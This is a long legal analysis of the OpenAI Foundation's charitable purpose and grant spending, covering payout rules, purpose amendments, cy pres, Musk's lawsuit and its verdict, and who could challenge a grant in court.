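Even if it spent nothing on jobs or communities, the Foundation would need 25 years at $1 billion a year, or two and a half years at $10 billion a year, to fulfil its $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience.

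Congress introduced the payout rule in 1969 because donors could take a tax deduction for giving money to their own foundation and then leave it invested indefinitely. Each year, a foundation must calculate 5 percent of the average value of its investments and spend about that much on its charitable work by the end of the following year. Grants, reasonable running costs and some charitable loans all count. A foundation that falls short owes a tax of 30 percent of the shortfall. If the rule applied to the OpenAI Foundation, and it had to pay out $10 billion but paid out only $1 billion, the tax would be $2.7 billion.

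The rule does not apply to public charities, and the Foundation still appears to be one. The nonprofit's 2024 tax return was almost certainly an ordinary Form 990, although Grantable, a database of funders, labels it a Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations. Grantable's entries for the required payout are blank, and the mission statement that attracted so much attention appears in a section of the return that belongs to the ordinary Form 990. This fits Aprill's conclusion that the Foundation is a public charity.

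The Foundation's tax status could change. The tests depend largely on where a charity's support comes from over five years, and a charity that relies on investment income without raising money from the public can become a private foundation. Neither a rise in the value of the Foundation's shares nor the profit from selling them counts as support, so its new wealth does not by itself make it a private foundation. Large dividends could make the tests harder to pass. The Foundation's next tax return or an IRS ruling would be better evidence of its current status than any outsider's analysis.

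The 5 percent figure is therefore a useful comparison, but the Foundation is not legally required to meet it. The board also has a practical excuse, since most of the Foundation's wealth is in shares that do not trade publicly and it made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. That excuse will weaken if the company goes public and the Foundation hires more people.

Faster spending would not necessarily help AI safety. A private foundation can meet the payout rule with any kind of charitable spending, so it could do so by giving $10 billion to hospitals.

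### How much goes to AI resilience?

The Foundation has not set aside a specific amount for AI safety. Its website describes the $25 billion as a commitment "across two programs", health and AI resilience, but the Foundation gives no figure for either. Taylor's $1 billion plan for the year from March 2026 covered four areas and also gave no breakdown.

The Foundation's later announcements give a rough idea of the balance. The table totals the minimum amounts it announced between April and October 2026, first without and then with its $250 million pledge for jobs, which was less firm than the rest. The totals exclude the joint programme with the Rockefeller Foundation.

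| Area | Amount | Share without the jobs pledge | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | $225 million | 54% | 34% |
| AI resilience | $130 million | 31% | 20% |
| Communities | $59.5 million | 14% | 9% |
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | – | 38% |

AI resilience is a substantial part of the total on either count, so it would be hard to argue that the board has abandoned safety. But resilience is a wider category than safety, and includes defences against pandemics and work on how AI affects young people. The Foundation has not published how much of the $130 million is for keeping control of powerful AI systems, and the amount may be small.

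The category can also be defined more broadly. Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, regards the work on jobs as part of the same agenda. If the board counted it that way, resilience would receive 57 percent of the money without any change to the grants. The board could therefore meet a minimum share partly by relabelling its programmes, which is another reason to doubt that a court would impose one.

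### The moral and strategic argument

The legal argument for putting safety first is weak, but the argument that the Foundation *should* spend more on it is much stronger. Suppose that loss of control would kill half of the world's 8 billion people, and that $1 billion of extra safety work would lower its three-year probability from Christiano's estimate of 15 percent to 14.9 percent. On average, that would save 4 million lives at $250 each, which few medical grants could match.

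Nobody knows whether $1 billion would have that effect. It might achieve far more, or it might achieve nothing if the developers ignored the research it paid for. Christiano's estimate is also one person's judgement. Another director could put the risk much lower, and might prefer to fund research on a disease that is certain to kill people over the next three years.

The law does not require directors to find the best use of a charity's money. A charity for the blind may train guide dogs even if surgery would help more people for the same sum. Donors might stop giving and critics might call the choice foolish, but the directors would still be acting within the charity's purpose. Likewise, the OpenAI Foundation's board would be acting within its purpose if it funded Alzheimer's research instead of a safety project that would have done more good.

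Still, some strategic reasons to prioritize AI safety apply more to the Foundation than to other funders. Governments and drug companies already spend heavily on medicine, whereas few funders of AI safety are nearly as wealthy as the Foundation. It can also pay independent researchers to look for faults in OpenAI's models more thoroughly than the company may be willing to. But AI safety is a small field and might not be able to absorb several billion dollars a year without much waste. The board could begin by paying to train more researchers, though Christiano is not sure there is enough time for that.

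## Could the Foundation change its purpose?

Under Delaware law, the Foundation's board could probably rewrite the purpose clause by a simple majority. It is much less certain that the board could then spend the Foundation's existing wealth on the new purpose. The other lawful way to fund a cause outside the purpose is cy pres, a court's power to redirect charitable assets to a similar purpose when the original can no longer sensibly be carried out. A court will not use that power just because another cause would do more good.

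### How a Delaware charity amends its purpose

Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a corporation "change, substitute, enlarge or diminish" its purposes. If the corporation has no shareholders, a majority of all its directors, not just those present, must vote for a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. The change takes effect once the corporation files it with the state. The Foundation has 11 directors, so six votes would be enough unless its current certificate requires more.

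A certificate can also require a vote of the corporation's members. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws gave members a vote on amendments but made the directors the only members, so the same people would have voted twice. The bylaws, however, prevented a board committee from amending the certificate by itself.

Delaware's amendment procedure does not require permission from a judge or an attorney general. In New York, a charity needs approval from a court or the attorney general before it files a new purpose, according to *Changing the Purposes Clause*, a Lawyers Alliance guide for nonprofits. OpenAI's agreement with California requires advance notice of a change to the company's mission, but not of a change to the Foundation's own purpose.

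The directors would still have to justify their votes. The agreement with California requires them to act to further the existing mission, and a director who voted to replace it with disaster relief could hardly claim to be doing that. A vote to add a sentence confirming that the Foundation may fund AI-assisted medicine would be much easier to defend, because the board could say it was clarifying the purpose.

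### Would a new purpose cover the old money?

Suppose the board amended the clause in 2027 so that the Foundation existed "to promote human well-being". If the new purpose covered everything the Foundation owned, the board could spend its roughly $200 billion stake on malaria nets. If it covered only what the Foundation received afterwards, the amendment would change almost nothing, because the Foundation gets very little in new donations.

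American law is divided on this. Katz describes a trend towards treating charitable corporations like businesses, whose boards can set new goals and use existing resources to pursue them. Under this approach, only gifts that donors restricted to a particular use must still serve the old purpose. He quotes a 2003 draft by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law often influence courts. The draft would have let a charitable corporation use its unrestricted assets for any purpose it had before or after an amendment.

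A lawyer for the Foundation should not rely much on that draft. The American Law Institute's *Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* describes the Institute's later Restatement, which sets out, as far as possible, a single law for charitable trusts and corporations. That aim is hard to reconcile with letting a corporation's board vote to redirect what a trustee could redirect only with a court's help. A Restatement also doesn't bind a court unless the court adopts it.

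Katz defends wide discretion for boards partly because it gives donors a choice. They can set up a trust if they want a fixed purpose, or give to a corporation if they want flexibility. He accepts that this works best for donors who know the difference. OpenAI's early backers included Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, who could afford good lawyers, but many donors to charities don't know that the legal form matters.

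Some states limit how a charity may use its assets after it changes its purpose. A Minnesota statute requires a charity that amends its articles to keep using its assets, including income, for the purposes for which it received them (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2017). In New York, according to the Lawyers Alliance, an officer of a charity adding a purpose must swear that its present assets will stay with the existing purposes and that only future assets will go to the new one.

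The leading New York case is *Alco Gravure v. Knapp*, which the state's Court of Appeals decided in 1985. Joseph Knapp had set up a foundation in 1923 to help employees of his companies and their families. By the 1980s hardly anyone was applying, and the foundation was paying federal tax because its main purpose favoured a private group of workers. Its trustees also ran a tax-exempt Knapp foundation in North Carolina. In 1983 they amended the New York foundation's certificate so that they could give its money to other charities founded by Knapp. They then sent $700,000 to the North Carolina foundation, which left $211,000 in the New York one.

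The attorney general did not object to the amendment, and a judge approved it. Two employees sued, as did a company that claimed to be a successor to one of Knapp's companies. The New York Court of Appeals held that the trustees could not use an amendment to redirect money the foundation had received for a limited purpose. A judge first had to review the change under New York's version of cy pres, which had not happened. The court did not decide whether the change would have passed that review.

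Judge Jasen dissented, arguing that the majority had undermined a law meant to give charities broad latitude to govern themselves. The majority relied on particular New York statutes, so the case does not bind a judge in Delaware or California. But it shows how a board can amend a charity's purpose correctly and still be unable to spend the charity's money on the new purpose.

California is likely to be strict as well. Katz quotes *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953), in which the California Supreme Court said that when a charity organised for a specific purpose accepts an asset, it holds that asset in trust for that purpose, as if the donor had written the restriction into the gift. Under that rule, the charity's purpose when it received an asset governs how it may use that asset. *Holt* and *Queen of Angels* also support this view, although neither decision depended on an amendment.

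The outcome in Delaware is harder to predict. The amendment statute does not address assets the corporation already holds. *Denckla* requires a charity to use its property solely for its corporate purposes, but the Foundation could argue that those purposes are whatever its amended certificate states. A challenger could reply that this would make the limit nearly worthless, since any board could escape it with a vote and a filing. Because Delaware favors flexible corporate law, the Foundation's argument is more likely to succeed, at least for money that donors gave without conditions.

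### What follows from OpenAI's own change of purpose?

OpenAI has already changed its purpose once, in April 2020. If the old purpose still covers assets held before then, some of the Foundation's money may be subject to that earlier clause rather than the one usually debated.

The *Petition for Attorney General Action* made this argument in April 2025, claiming that OpenAI could not lawfully use donations from before the amendment, "or the products developed with those resources", for the new mission. The petition objected to the loss of the open-source commitment, but its reasoning would apply to every other difference between the two clauses.

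The 2015 certificate offers some support. It "irrevocably dedicated" the nonprofit's property to the purposes in Article Third. If that means Article Third as it stood in 2015, the board could not release the property by rewriting the article. If it means Article Third as amended from time to time, the property became dedicated to the new purpose, but then "irrevocably" meant little more than that the property would stay charitable. OpenAI's first bylaws also allowed for the possibility that a charitable trust might limit some of its funds. The board could redirect money from a withdrawn grant to other purposes in the certificate, "subject to any charitable trust imposed on such funds".

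A court that accepted the argument would then have to decide which assets count as old. According to OpenAI's lawyers, the nonprofit transferred assets to its for-profit business in 2019 and received an equity stake of equal value, based on an independent valuation. It exchanged that stake for its present shares in 2025. Under trust law, property received in exchange for trust property usually belongs to the trust as well. If a trustee sells a trust's painting and buys a house with the proceeds, the house belongs to the trust. The Foundation's shares could therefore be subject to the 2015 purpose even though it received them ten years later.

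But most of the shares' value comes from work and investment after April 2020. The table gives three ways a court might draw the line, using Not for Private Gain's figure of $130.5 million for all donations to OpenAI.

| What the 2015 purpose still covers | Rough amount | Effect on the Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Early donations it has not yet spent | Probably little or nothing | None |
| Early donations at their original value | At most $130.5 million, under 0.07% of a $200 billion stake | It could comply by funding that much AI research |
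| Everything that grew out of them | Up to the whole stake | Most grants would have to fund AI technology |

If the earlier purpose were revived, the Foundation could still pay for AI-designed Alzheimer's drugs and technical research on keeping AI under control, since both develop AI-related technology. It would struggle to justify retraining workers, studying AI policy or buying air filters to protect against engineered viruses. Critics who want more spending on AI risk would gain little from the change, because the earlier purpose did not mention safety.

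A judge would have good reasons to avoid that result. OpenAI probably spent many of the early donations on AI research, as the 2015 clause intended, and the new purpose still includes funding AI research. Katz cites a Massachusetts case, *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986), in which the court suggested that a charity cannot freely use its old funds for new purposes unlike its former ones. OpenAI's old and new purposes differ, but they are similar enough for the Foundation to argue that it passes that test.

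### When can a court redirect charitable money?

Cy pres takes its name from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Judges developed it for trusts whose founders were dead and could not change their instructions. If someone in 1850 had left money to free people from slavery in the United States, for example, the trustees would have needed another use for it after 1865.

A court traditionally asks three things:

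- **Has the purpose failed?** It must have become unlawful, impossible or impracticable, or the charity must have already achieved it.
- **Did the giver have a general charitable intent?** A woman who left money to one school for the blind may have wanted to help blind people generally, or only that school. Under the traditional rule, a court could redirect the money only if she had the wider aim.
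- **Is the new purpose close enough?** A different school for the blind would be a natural choice, and an opera house would not.

The modern rules are looser. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, which Katz quotes, requires a new purpose that "reasonably approximates" the old one, and makes cy pres available by default unless the terms of the trust provide otherwise. *Beyond Donor Intent* argues that once a purpose has failed, courts should stop guessing at the donor's hidden preferences and impose a reasonable change after weighing the charity's needs, the public benefit and the risk of discouraging future donors. In a 1986 case about dividing a dissolved charity's assets, the New York Court of Appeals told judges to consider the source of the assets, the terms of the charity's certificate and what the charity had actually done.

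The Restatement (Third) also lets a court redirect money when devoting all of it to the original purpose would be wasteful. The New York Community Trust (2013) reads this as applying only if the assets have grown dramatically since the gift. Katz calls the wastefulness rule controversial and notes that it covers only the surplus.

The OpenAI Foundation is one of the few charities whose assets have grown that much. Even so, it is hard to call any of its $200 billion surplus, because its purpose includes spreading AGI's benefits to everyone, and $200 billion is only $25 for each of the world's 8 billion people. The board might argue that AI safety researchers could never use that much money, but safety is only part of the purpose.

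California courts apply the traditional doctrine, including looking for general charitable intent. Delaware has a statute for charitable trusts, which the Court of Chancery applies in extreme cases, such as when a purpose has become unlawful. Both states have adopted a uniform law on charities' funds, which lets a court change a donor's restriction that has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. That law covers conditions in a gift, so it would help more with an old donation for a particular project than with the Foundation's general purpose.

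General charitable intent would probably be the easiest element for the Foundation to prove. The 2015 certificate began with charitable and educational purposes in general, and its dissolution clause allowed any charity to receive the remaining assets. The Foundation would have much more trouble proving that its purpose had failed, since AI companies are still racing to build AGI and nobody has yet ensured that everyone will benefit.

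The Foundation doesn't need to change its purpose to make a grant that already fits it. If AI-assisted Alzheimer's research is one way to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, the board can fund it under the current purpose. Applying for cy pres could hurt the Foundation by implying that the grant was outside the purpose. A board that was unsure about a large grant could instead ask a court to interpret the purpose clause.

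### Why the Buck Trust could not leave Marin County

The best-known American case about moving charitable money to a better use involved Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. Beryl Buck, a widow who lived there, died in 1975 and left most of her estate to help the county's needy and for other charitable purposes there. The San Francisco Foundation was to distribute the money.

The estate included roughly $10 million of shares in a small oil company. Shell bought the company in 1979, raising the value of Buck's gift to about $260 million. By the mid-1980s it was worth about $400 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the United States, and the San Francisco Foundation saw much greater poverty across the bay in Oakland.

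In 1984 the foundation asked a court to let it spend part of the income in four neighbouring counties. It argued that Buck could not have foreseen the windfall, and that keeping so much money in Marin was an inefficient way to do good. Marin officials and California's attorney general opposed the request. The foundation gave up during the trial in 1986 and resigned its role, and the judge rejected its case. There were still needy people and useful charities in Marin, so the purpose had not failed. Spending the money where Buck had asked was not impracticable just because it might achieve more elsewhere.

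A new Marin Community Foundation took over. Consistent with the wording of the will, some of the income went to large projects based in the county that could help people anywhere, including a research institute on ageing.

The ruling came from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges. A lawyer today could also argue that the oil windfall was the kind of surplus covered by the waste test in the Restatement (Third), which came later. Even so, the case remains the obvious one to cite against anyone who wants to override a charity's purpose on grounds of effectiveness.

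The Buck ruling weakens arguments on both sides of the debate about the OpenAI Foundation. Even if malaria nets would save more lives per dollar than anything connected with AI, that would not let the Foundation buy them if they fall outside its purpose. Grants for Alzheimer's research that fall within its purpose would not become unlawful just because preventing an AI catastrophe would save more lives.

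### What if AGI arrived and the board declared success?

Suppose OpenAI builds AGI in 2030, and the board announces that the mission is complete and proposes to spend the Foundation's wealth on clean water and primary schools.

The announcement would be premature. The Foundation exists to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, so much of its work begins when AGI arrives. If AGI had put millions of people out of work, or if only rich countries could use it, the purpose would not be fulfilled. Even if AGI were benefiting everyone, the board would have to consider whether that would last.

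Suppose that by 2045 AGI has been safe for fifteen years, nearly everyone can use it, and governments supervise it competently. The case that OpenAI's purpose has been fulfilled would be much stronger. *Restricted Charitable Gifts* describes a similar problem, in which a donor pays for research into a cure for the Zika virus. If scientists find the cure, other mosquito-borne viruses will still be killing people, and a court could let the charity work on those.

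Clean water may be too far from AGI to serve as a substitute purpose. A judge looking for a closer one might prefer ensuring that another powerful technology, such as engineered biology, benefits everyone. The board could also amend the certificate, which would be simpler in Delaware but would not settle the dispute about old assets.

The Foundation might not need either route. By 2045, much of its income could come from work that AGI had actually done, so the argument that wells already fit its purpose would be much stronger than it is today. The board could strengthen that argument further by using AGI to decide where to drill.

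### Why OpenAI did not follow the health insurers

Charities have redirected large sums before. In the 1990s, many nonprofit health insurers and hospitals became for-profit companies or sold their businesses to such companies. These charities could no longer pursue their purposes by running the businesses, so regulators required the value of the businesses to go to independent foundations, which usually funded health more broadly. An insurer's assets might pay for rural clinics, for example, which is a different activity but serves a closely related purpose.

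The *Petition for Attorney General Action* asked California to treat OpenAI in the same way. Two of the people who signed it ran foundations that had come out of such conversions, the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation. They and the other petitioners wanted the attorney general to:

- stop the restructuring until the state had resolved its concerns;
- account for everything the nonprofit had received, spent and developed;
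- value its assets at no less than $97.4 billion, the amount Musk and other investors had offered for them;
- give the assets to charities with no ties to OpenAI.

The petitioners wanted the money to go to recipients with the skills to advance OpenAI's own charitable purposes, not just to any good cause, and they referred to the goals in its certificate. Those recipients would therefore have faced the same argument about Alzheimer's and food banks.

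OpenAI's lawyers replied five weeks later that nothing was being converted, because the nonprofit would keep control and its existing for-profit business would only take a new legal form. They added that the 1990s cases had relied on a California statute about nonprofits that run health facilities, which did not apply to OpenAI. They also argued that Musk's offer was irrelevant because control was not for sale.

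The reply was right about OpenAI's plan at the time, but the petition addressed an earlier plan, which OpenAI had dropped only ten days before its lawyers wrote the reply. The comparison with health insurers fit the April plan much better than the May one. The point about the statute also covered only part of the petitioners' legal argument, because they relied on general charitable trust law as well.

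Even under the new plan, the nonprofit traded its valuable right to all profits above the investors' caps for ordinary shares. Public Citizen argued in its September 2025 *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that any payment for that right should go to independent charities, because a grantmaker under OpenAI's influence would act as an arm of the business. Public Citizen preferred dissolving the nonprofit and giving its assets to new charities that would pursue the original mission.

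The attorneys general did neither. The nonprofit received shares worth about $130 billion in the deal, well above the minimum the petitioners had asked for. Those shares were about 26 percent of the company, a smaller proportion than Musk's $97.4 billion bid, which was about a third of the $300 billion valuation that the petition cited. But Musk had also been bidding for control, which the Foundation kept.

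The health model fits OpenAI poorly mainly because OpenAI's charity needs control over the company. After a conversion, an independent foundation could improve people's health without controlling the insurer, but OpenAI's purpose depends heavily on how the company builds and releases AGI. A fully independent charity might have made better grants, but it could not have stopped the company from releasing a dangerous AI system.

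## Who could challenge a grant?

Very few people could take the Foundation to court over a grant. The attorneys general of Delaware and California are best placed to do so. A current director could probably sue too, and an early donor might be able to in limited circumstances. Almost everyone else would lose before a judge considered whether the grant fitted OpenAI's purpose. Elon Musk is the only challenger who has taken a related question to trial, and he lost because he sued too late.

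| Challenger | What they would have to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | The grant is outside the purpose, or the directors breached a duty | The office has to think the case worth bringing |
| Current director | The same | Delaware may require the director to sue as a member |
| Donor | The Foundation misused money given on particular terms | Most gifts have no such terms |
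| Relator (a private person suing in the state's name) | The same as an attorney general | The attorney general can refuse permission |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | The Foundation broke tax law | It cannot enforce the purpose clause |
| Member of the public | A special interest in the charity's assets | Hardly anyone has one |

### Officials and directors

An attorney general could successfully challenge a grant by proving that it was outside the charitable purpose, or that the directors breached a duty by approving it. The attorney general does not have to show that the grant harmed anyone in particular.

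OpenAI might dispute how far California's law reaches, since the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. Its lawyers set that argument aside in a May 2025 letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. But in Musk's case, they argued that a California statute on who may sue over a charitable trust did not apply to a Delaware nonprofit. The judge disagreed, because OpenAI had its main office in California, had built up its charitable assets there and had allegedly breached its duties there. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, but Bonta's lawyers would cite it.

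Directors can sue in California partly because an attorney general can't watch every charity closely. The California Supreme Court gave that reason in *Holt*, a suit by three trustees of an osteopathic college. The court wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation", but it saw little danger of that from trustees, who are few and responsible for running the charity.

Delaware normally lets a nonprofit's members sue on its behalf, but a director who is not a member may not be able to. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws made the directors its only members. If that is still true, a dissenting director could sue as a member.

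A director who resigned in protest over a grant before suing would probably lose the right to challenge it. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, tried to sue on OpenAI's behalf over alleged self-dealing, meaning transactions in which a director has a financial interest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim in its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) because neither was still a member, director or officer.

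### Donors and relators

Donors usually have no right to sue a charity that later disappoints them. Sam Brunson, a nonprofit law professor at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that their recourse is to stop donating. He described fraud as the exception, but the donor would have to prove that the charity lied when it asked for the money.

A donor who attached terms to a gift is in a stronger position to sue. In a 2005 California case, *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery. If the university broke the gift's conditions, the money was to go to another medical school. The donor claimed that the university had failed to appoint a qualified surgeon, and the court allowed the suit.

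That case would not help most people who wanted to challenge a Foundation grant. Suppose a donor gave OpenAI $1 million in 2016 on the condition that it fund open-source software. The donor could complain if OpenAI spent that money on something else. But to challenge a grant, the donor would have to persuade a judge that the condition carried over from the money to the Foundation's shares.

A relator sues in the state's name with the attorney general's permission. Musk and Zilis asked California for this status. The state served its refusal on 14 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes the letter, in which a senior lawyer in Attorney General Bonta's office wrote that the proposed suit did not serve the overall public interest. She added that Musk appeared to want the charitable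 assets for himself, whereas a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome. When Musk's side asked again, she replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", MLex reported that June in *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

The refusal was about Musk and was not an endorsement of OpenAI's conduct. A consumer group that wanted nothing for itself would be a more suitable relator than a business rival. A charity whose grant application the Foundation had rejected would have a problem similar to Musk's, especially if it asked the court to give it the money.

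### The IRS and the rest of humanity

The IRS could act if the Foundation's grants broke federal tax law, for example by mainly benefiting the company. It can tax insiders who receive excessive benefits, and in a serious case it can revoke a charity's tax exemption. But it would have no reason to act on a complaint that a charitable grant, such as one to a food bank, had too little to do with AGI.

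Members of the public need a special interest in a charity before they can sue. The employees in *Alco Gravure* had one because they belonged to a small, identifiable group that the Knapp foundation existed to help. The OpenAI Foundation exists to help everyone, so no ordinary beneficiary has a stronger claim than any other.

The Foundation is meant to benefit all of humanity, but almost no one can sue over its grants. If every beneficiary could sue, one person could demand more money for AI safety while another demanded more for medicine, and the Foundation would have to pay lawyers to answer both. Part of the attorney general's role is to decide which complaints deserve a lawsuit.

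Outsiders therefore mostly write letters. Public Citizen, for example, announced in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* that it had again urged Bonta to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status. A letter can give an attorney general evidence and publicity but can't force the office to act.

### What Musk claimed

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. He filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024. By November the case had grown to 26 claims by Musk, his AI company xAI and Zilis against defendants including Microsoft and Bonta.

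Musk's claim closest to OpenAI's purpose was breach of charitable trust. He argued that he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. If so, OpenAI held his gifts in trust and was bound by those terms. He claimed that OpenAI broke them when it moved its staff and technology into a for-profit business and Microsoft invested billions of dollars in that business.

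No contract or gift document set out any such terms, so Musk relied heavily on emails. In June 2015, for example, Altman sent him a plan for a nonprofit whose technology would be used "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In September 2017 Musk told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

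OpenAI's main answer was that Musk had donated for its general purposes and had not restricted the money to a specific one. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose can. For instance, if someone gives a hospital $1,000 without restrictions, the hospital can spend it on anything within its purposes. If the donor gives the money for medical research, the hospital might hold it in trust for research.

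### The rulings before trial

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made her first important ruling on the trust claim in March 2025, when Musk asked her to stop OpenAI from restructuring while the case continued. She refused, calling his chance of proving the claim a "toss-up". The emails were suggestive, but there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She still offered an early trial, because the public had an interest in preventing an unlawful conversion.

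In October 2025 OpenAI asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit to reject his trust claim without a trial, arguing that he had no right to sue and that there was no trust for him to enforce (OpenAI, 2025). She refused on 15 January 2026. FindLaw has the full ruling, titled *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

She relied on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts to decide whether Musk had standing, or the right to sue. It lets a settlor, the person who creates a charitable trust, sue to enforce it. The previous edition allowed this only if the settlor had a special interest. OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the change, but she found that California courts had treated the newer edition as an update of the old one. She also found that Musk had a special interest, which would satisfy the older rule.

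OpenAI also objected to Musk's standing because much of his money had reached it through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity. The donor takes a tax deduction immediately and later recommends where the money should go, but the sponsor owns it and doesn't have to follow the advice. OpenAI argued that Musk had given up any legal interest in the money when he paid it into the funds. The judge rejected this because the sponsors had passed the money on as Musk advised, and because ruling otherwise would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

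The ruling on standing helps donors who attach terms to their gifts, but only if the gift created a trust, because otherwise the donor is not a settlor. The judge did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created one. She found conflicting evidence about his two alleged terms and left the dispute for trial. A donor who gave money without conditions would still face Brunson's general rule.

### The trial and the verdict

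Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Two claims against OpenAI remained when the trial began two days later: breach of charitable trust, and unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense. The judge used an advisory jury, whose findings could guide but not bind her.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, summed up the case as "You can't steal a charity." He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He also questioned Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about a private 2017 note in which Brockman wrote that turning the nonprofit into a for-profit without Musk would be "morally bankrupt."

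OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had wanted control of a for-profit OpenAI and had sued only after starting a competitor. They also argued that his donations were not specific enough to create a trust and that OpenAI had spent them years earlier, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported.

The jury did not have to choose between these accounts, because the first question on its verdict form was about timing. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. Since he sued in August 2024, his claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that it had announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, or at least that he was unaware of it until then.

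On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors unanimously found that both claims had been filed too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding, saying that substantial evidence supported it, and dismissed the claims the same day, including the related claim against Microsoft.

The verdict interrupted a hearing on what Musk could have won. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the Foundation as much as $150 billion. He also wanted Altman and Brockman to lose their posts and the court to dismantle the for-profit business.

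Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) noted that an appeal would be difficult because the deadline depended on a factual question. Appeals courts are usually reluctant to overturn a factual finding supported by evidence.

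Musk's lawyers were still preparing the appeal in late May, according to Swift (2026), *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. No news outlet appears to have reported a filing by early December. The delay may not mean much, because a losing party normally has to wait to appeal until the trial court has dealt with every claim, and Musk's antitrust claims were still waiting for a possible second phase.

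### What the verdict left undecided

The court did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI broke one. It also did not need to interpret the purpose clause that governs the Foundation's grants today. That clause dates from 2020, and Musk's case concerned the terms of gifts he began making in 2016.

The trial also gives no guidance on whether safety must come first. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety. She accepted that a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI damaging humanity, but said "that is not this trial".

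Even a complete victory for Musk might not have resolved the dispute over grants. If the Foundation had received another $150 billion, its directors would still have had to decide whether its purpose covered Alzheimer's research. A ruling that OpenAI must stay open source would have given them little guidance on whether the Foundation could fund food banks.

Musk lost because he sued too late, but there should still be time to challenge the Foundation's recent grants. A lawsuit filed in 2027 over a grant from December 2025 would be well within the three-year limit. California gives its attorney general, Bonta, ten years to sue over a charitable trust, which is longer than a private donor has.

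### How a judge would review a grant

A judge would decide for herself what the purpose clause means. If the clause excludes a grant, the directors can't defend it by showing that they thought hard about it. But if the clause allows the grant, the judge would not ask whether it was the best use of the money.

Many disputes would involve both the meaning of the clause and a prediction about the recipient. Suppose a judge decided that a community grant must have a real connection to AI. The board might have expected the recipient to use AI to translate its leaflets, while the attorney general might think this was never likely. The judge would decide what the clause means, but she would probably accept the board's prediction if it was honest and reasonable.

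Courts defer to directors in this way because of the business judgment rule. To overcome it, a challenger has to show that the directors were uninformed, acted in bad faith or had a conflicting interest. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough, because Delaware courts generally look for gross negligence. Approving a $50 million programme without asking what it was for might be grossly negligent, but relying on competent staff to check 208 applications would not be.

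Conflicts of interest weaken the rule. If most of the directors who approved a transaction had a conflict, a Delaware court would usually require them to prove that the transaction was entirely fair to the corporation, which is a much harder test to pass. The judge would examine both its terms and how the directors reached their decision.

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they owe duties to both. A director who votes for a grant that brings the company customers may be helping its other investors at the Foundation's expense.

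Serving on both boards does not create a conflict in every decision. A grant for a food bank's new freezer would bring the company some goodwill at most, and a judge would probably still apply the business judgment rule. A $30 million grant for hospitals to buy software built on OpenAI's models would be different. The board could ask Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two directors who are not on the company's board, to decide on it as a committee. Their approval would be much more convincing if they had their own advisers and real power to refuse.

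Directors can also have personal conflicts of interest. Musk's lawyers presented evidence that Altman owned stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion Energy and the chipmaker Cerebras, which had made large deals with OpenAI. If the Foundation considered paying a university to rent Cerebras computers, Altman should take no part in the decision.

A grant could be found fair and still fall outside the Foundation's charitable purpose. Even if the hospitals got the software at an excellent price, the Foundation would still need to explain how the grant helps AGI benefit humanity.

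### A suit over one community grant

Suppose that Delaware's attorney general challenged the grant to Franklin Food Bank, and that the grant was for $200,000, close to the average for the December 2025 round.

The attorney general would probably sue the Foundation, and perhaps the directors who approved the grant, in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The attorney general might allege that the food bank had no plans for AI, that the Foundation attached no conditions and that the money bought a freezer. The attorney general could ask the court to declare the grant ultra vires (beyond the Foundation's powers), forbid similar grants and make the directors repay the $200,000 to the Foundation.

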